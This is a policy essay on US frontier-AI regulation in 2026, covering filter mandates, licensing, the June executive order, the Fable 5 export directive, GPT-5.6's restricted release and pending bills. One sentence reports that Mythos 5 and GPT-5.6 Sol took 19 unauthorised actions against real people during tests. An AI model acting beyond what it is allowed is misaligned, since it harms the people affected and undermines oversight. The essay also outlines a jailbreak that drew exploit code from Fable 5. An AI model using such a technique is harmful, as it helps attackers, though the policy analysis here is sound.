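AI safeguards become outdated much faster than seat belts because attackers learn and models improve, so a test that was difficult last year becomes useless. A rule can also lock in an old design. If a law in 2025 had required the exact filter that Anthropic then used, that filter would still be blocking more than seven times as many exchanges as the 2026 version does. This is a strong objection to naming a product in a statute, but a much weaker one to a performance standard whose test set an agency can revise, as CISA does with its catalogue of exploited flaws. The agency would need expert staff and would still be behind the newest attacks. But known types of attack, for which defences already existed, broke the weakest models in FAR.AI's test, so even a slightly outdated standard would have improved them.

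Models with downloadable weights pose a harder problem. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this works well for open protein models and does little damage to their other abilities, but that users may be able to undo it with further training.

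A filter mandate therefore protects mainly against misuse of closed models, and its value depends on how far open models trail behind. If an open model reaches the same dangerous capability six months later, the filter provides about six months of protection. That time is useful if governments use it to add protections outside the model, such as DNA screening or fixes for vulnerable software. A mandate for closed models alone could also push some users, including malicious ones, towards open models sooner.

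Critics also fear that companies will satisfy a checklist and stop thinking about safety. The Boeing 737 MAX met its certification requirements and was still unsafe. This criticism applies most to AI rules that require documents, because a company can describe a process without showing that it protects anyone. The Future of Life Institute found that published frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers.

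A required result leaves less room for empty compliance, but it can still lead a company to focus on only what the test measures. Regulators could counter this by keeping some of the test secret and changing it often. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks when it published its results, and it warns that passing does not show that a model is secure. Regulators could also copy NHTSA's checks on cars. They could buy access to each model as an ordinary customer would, run the tests themselves and order a correction when a model fails, without waiting for the company's report.

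## What would licensing frontier AI involve, and what has been tried?

A filter standard protects against the attacks its drafters know about. A licence would also let a government hold back a model over a danger it suspects but cannot yet measure. The United States came close to such a system in 2026 without passing a law. Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, officials issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to delay the full release of its own.

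### What a licence has to specify

A licensing law has to specify what triggers the requirement, at what stage it applies, what the developer must show, who decides, and how the authority can withdraw permission.

The simplest trigger is training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model. A developer knows this figure before training starts, so a government can use it to require permission for the training itself. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies renting out computing power may notice a large training run that the developer has not reported. But compute is an indirect measure of danger. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore treats compute as a starting point, which regulators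 should refine as they learn which training runs produce dangerous abilities.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training | Misses efficient models |
| Measured capability | Closest to the danger | Known only once a model exists |
| Spending on development | Appears in company accounts | Prices change, and firms can split a project |
| The company, for example by revenue | Covers everything the firm does, including internal use | Misses a small firm with a dangerous model |

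A licensing requirement could apply before a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Release is the easiest stage to police, but *Frontier AI Regulation* gives two reasons to start earlier. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often let staff and contractors use it first. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were running partly on a model the company had not released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A licence required only for release would not have covered that model.

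To get permission, a developer might have to stay under set thresholds, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, or present a safety case, which is an argument that the whole system is safe. Developers know in advance what a threshold requires, and a few officials can apply it, but it covers only dangers that people already know how to test for. A safety case can address new dangers because it has to cover the whole system, but the outcome depends on whether officials have the skill to find a weak step in the argument.

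It also matters which body decides. An intelligence agency can draw on secret knowledge of attacks but cannot easily explain its decisions. A civilian agency can publish its reasons. A court can hear both sides but needs time and evidence.

Whether a model can be withdrawn depends mainly on how people access it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so for open models only the decision made before release matters.

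### The idea from 2023 to 2024

Both industry leaders and critics called for licensing early on. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a regime like the FDA's. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The regime would cover developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

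Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out the argument in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* the same year. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

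The paper still recommended licences only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, but that governments could start on safety standards and reporting duties immediately.

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell gave several reasons why drug approval fits AI poorly. The product is hard to define. A firm can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and either change can alter the risk, so it is unclear which changes create a new product that needs approval. Evidence is also harder to combine. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

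AI harms are also less well known than the side effects that drug trials look for. Some have probabilities that nobody can yet estimate, and others have not been imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find faults, covers only the faults that testers think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

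Finally, the risk can spread beyond the product and its maker. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone can steal a withheld AI model or build a similar one. The companies that deploy a model also make decisions that affect its safety, often without the developer's expertise or inside information.

Carpenter and Ezell did not conclude that licensing is impossible. An AI version would need the drug regulator's powers to require tests and to refuse permission. High training costs might also leave only a few large developers, which would be easier to oversee. They recommended that governments experiment and learn from other kinds of AI rules while test methods improve. By 2026 tests for hacking had improved a good deal, since evaluators could count the software flaws that a model found and the simulated networks it broke into. That is probably one reason the American order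 of June 2026 dealt mainly with hacking.

### An order that ruled out licensing

Some Trump administration officials had compared their plans with an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he disliked the text (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order gives it 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had asked for 14 days.

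Trump signed the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It tells officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

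- ask whether a model in development is covered
- give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The order also states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for AI models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework voluntary in form but describes substantial government involvement, with NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

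### Fable 5: three days on sale, 19 days off

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A firm that verified its customers' identities might have been able to keep serving Americans.

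Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

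The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models identified the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government has published no analysis that contradicts it.

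Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

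On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Officials published no standard for either decision. In practice, Anthropic had to close one reported gap, which was much less than proving the model safe. It also promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

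Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A government could turn a scale like this into a licensing threshold by setting the score at which it would act.

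### GPT-5.6: a request that OpenAI accepted

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

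On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected them to vet each customer. It judged that the strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In its announcement, OpenAI accepted the restricted release as a temporary step but objected to making it the long-term default, saying this would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

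CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
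|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to security partners | 26 June, to about 20 companies |
| Government action | Binding export controls | Binding export controls | Request |
| Wider access | 1 July | From 26 June, for selected organisations | 9 July |
| Length of restriction | 19 days | 14 days for the first organisations | 13 days |
| Published standard | None | None | None |
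| Known result | New classifier, more false alarms | Promise to work on security assessments | Further tests |

### A licence in practice?

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This is compatible with the White House's denial, because lifting an export control requires a government decision, while OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request. But refusing would have been risky, because OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic lost both of its models.

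The Cato Institute called the result a "licensing system in disguise". It objected that nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous or what made them safe again. Officials published no reasoning and allowed no appeal, and the companies could not have foreseen the use of export controls. Cato also warned that a president could use such powers against companies he dislikes. It opposes a licensing agency like the FDA but considers the informal version worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has to follow procedures that Congress set.

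Much of this criticism holds up. Cato also claims that companies that refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but this has less support. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the directive was not punishment for refusing. The directive raises a different problem, because cooperating did not protect Anthropic.

In the order, the administration argues that advanced models bring new national security risks and that the country should deploy the best and most secure technology quickly. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds the protection of critical infrastructure. Early access for selected partners could let a utility or hospital repair its software before attackers get the same tool. Keeping a hacking threshold secret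 can also help, since companies could train a model to score just below a published one. The delays were short too, with Fable unavailable for less than a ninth of the FDA's 180-day statutory review period.

The government has not published the evidence needed to judge whether either restriction prevented harm. Keeping a benchmark secret does not explain why officials could not give Anthropic a written reason.

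The finished framework did little to address these complaints. The administration said it had met the August deadline but would not reveal the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. People familiar with the framework told Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review they must keep it in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access, which would restrict some internal use as well as release.

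### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed none of the proposals for frontier AI. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Strategy | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safeguard mandate, mainly documents | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June |
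| FRONTIER Act | Civilian oversight | Not reported | Before Congress by August |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Safeguard mandate plus emergency power | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Introduced 23 July |
| Senate draft | Duty of care plus power to block | Government could stop a release, subject to court challenge | No text by mid-September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory government testing | Not reported | Not passed |
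| Anthropic's draft | Power to block through a court | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked 16 October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition | Complete ban on covered systems | Introduced in September |

The Great American AI Act is closest to the state laws on frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They would also have to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released the draft for comment. Trahan, who also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian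 agency, where people can see and question it.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed requiring the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down or restrict it in certain emergencies, such as a loss of human control. A company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million. Requiring the switch is a safeguard mandate, while the power to order a shutdown gives the government one of the main benefits of a licence without a review before launch.

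The Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government, and who would run the safety tests was also in dispute.

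Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part. He said of Trump's voluntary order, "I would go farther," according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

Anthropic wrote after the Fable directive that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law. Under the draft bill that Politico published in October, the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web, which also reported that safety advocates thought the draft too weak. Such a test would probably have prevented the Fable directive, given what Anthropic found about the jailbreak. But it would also require officials to prove the danger before acting, as OSHA has had to do since the Supreme Court's 1980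 benzene ruling.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, Reason magazine reported in November. It is a ban rather than a licensing scheme, because a developer could not get a covered system approved by showing evidence that it is safe.

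None of the other bills, as reported, requires explicit approval for every frontier model. Under the Senate and Anthropic drafts, a company could release its model unless the government acted. American drug law worked in a similar way before 1962. This approach limits delay, but the government needs enough information and staff to object in time.

### Who would a licence help?

Smaller AI companies worry that licensing would protect the largest ones. Only a handful of firms were present when officials explained the August framework, according to Nolan. OpenAI could afford to station experts in Washington, and Anthropic could offer staff and computing power for tests. If dealing with the regulator takes a team costing $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but half for one earning $10 million.

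A high threshold solves much of this problem by exempting small firms, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Exempt companies may still lose business. Makers of open models told Nolan that customers may prefer closed products that seem to have government approval. Ariel Stern's research on medical devices found that guidelines helped newcomers, and published tests would do the same. The American framework is secret, so it doesn't help them in this way.

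### Models that a licence cannot reach

Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's tests shows the limits of licensing American models. If a weaker foreign model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days gave little protection against that technique. The August framework also appears to leave out open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

A licence is more useful when the new model can do something that no available model can. Its benefit, like that of a filter mandate, then lasts until other models catch up. If that takes six months, a 30-day review uses a sixth of the developer's lead, and the 90-day review in the May draft would have used half. Longer reviews leave more time to find problems but could push customers towards unlicensed models.

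### Free speech

AI models produce text, and the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to forbid speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and had to seek a prompt court ruling. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code violated free speech. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the courts never settled whether such licensing was constitutional.

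A licence based on a model's score in a hacking test would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions the model expresses. The conditions in *Freedman* also suggest a workable design, with a short deadline, written reasons and fast access to a judge. The Senate draft allows a court challenge, but the process behind the Fable directive met none of these conditions.

### Weak tests

Anthropic reported that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Within three days of its release, officials were acting on a technique that had worked against the safeguards. The technique may have been trivial, as Anthropic argues, but the episode shows that a long review can miss something outsiders soon find.

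An imperfect test can still be useful if dangerous models do enough harm. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags half of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It stops 5 dangerous models and 99 safe ones. Of the 896 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 0.56 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 1 per cent before the test. The test is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

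### Harm that nobody can undo

That ratio could easily exceed 20 if a model helped someone release a pathogen or disable a power grid. The earlier break-even calculation for rare catastrophes also depends on judging how large the loss could be. Carpenter and Ezell caution against imposing the strictest rule just because an exercise can produce a horrific scenario, since regulators should also consider how people would respond to it.

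A regulator can correct some mistakes with hosted models after launch, because the developer can switch them off. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 on the evening it received the directive. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so the case for requiring permission before release is strongest for very capable open models. Yet the American framework seems to cover only closed ones. Licensing open models would be hard on their makers, who often rely on others to find faults after publication, but a government could limit the burden by setting the threshold well above what existing open models can do.

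Approval at release also comes too late to prevent some harms. In the British institute's accident in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests with key safeguards switched off. Requiring approval for the public versions could not have prevented this.

### Safeguards as the conditions of a licence

Governments can both approve models and require safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a deployment licence that developers would receive only if they met safety standards and keep only if they continued to meet them. The proposed standards include a thorough risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules that match the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.

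The requirements that current evidence supports, such as isolated hacking tests and tested weapons filters, could serve as the baseline for every large developer. Companies could certify their own compliance, as carmakers do.

Only a model above a capability threshold would need a further review, which would reserve scarce experts for a few models a year. Its developer would notify the authority and wait, perhaps for 30 days. The authority could then allow the release, add conditions, or block it with written reasons that a court could examine.

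A licence could require a staged release like that of GPT-5.6, in which a small group uses the model first. Drug trials and graduated driving licences limit harm in the same way. When the danger is hacking, the early users can also protect people who never use the model by repairing widely used software.

Conditions need enforcement, however. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they promised at approval. An AI regulator could check hosted models itself, but only if the law gives it access and Congress pays for the staff.

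### Trading state laws for a federal one

Several federal proposals, including the Senate and Anthropic drafts, would override state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of its draft was "not precise enough" and would change. The Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use.

A document from Trahan's office names some of the laws that this would affect, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its requirement to mark AI-made content. The duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. California's rules on companion chatbots would probably survive because they concern how people use AI.

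The bill would give developers a single set of rules, and its maximum fine of $1 million a day is much higher than New York's $1 million for a first violation. But states could no longer add their own protections. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stronger rules, said the bill would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces.

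By Steinhauser's test, the override's start date matters a great deal, because federal agencies can be as late with their rules as NHTSA has been. If Congress blocked state laws at once and an AI agency took three years to write its standards, developers would be free of the state duties before the federal ones existed, and the override would expire just as the federal standards arrived. Congress could prevent this by letting each state requirement lapse only when a federal one at least as strong takes effect.
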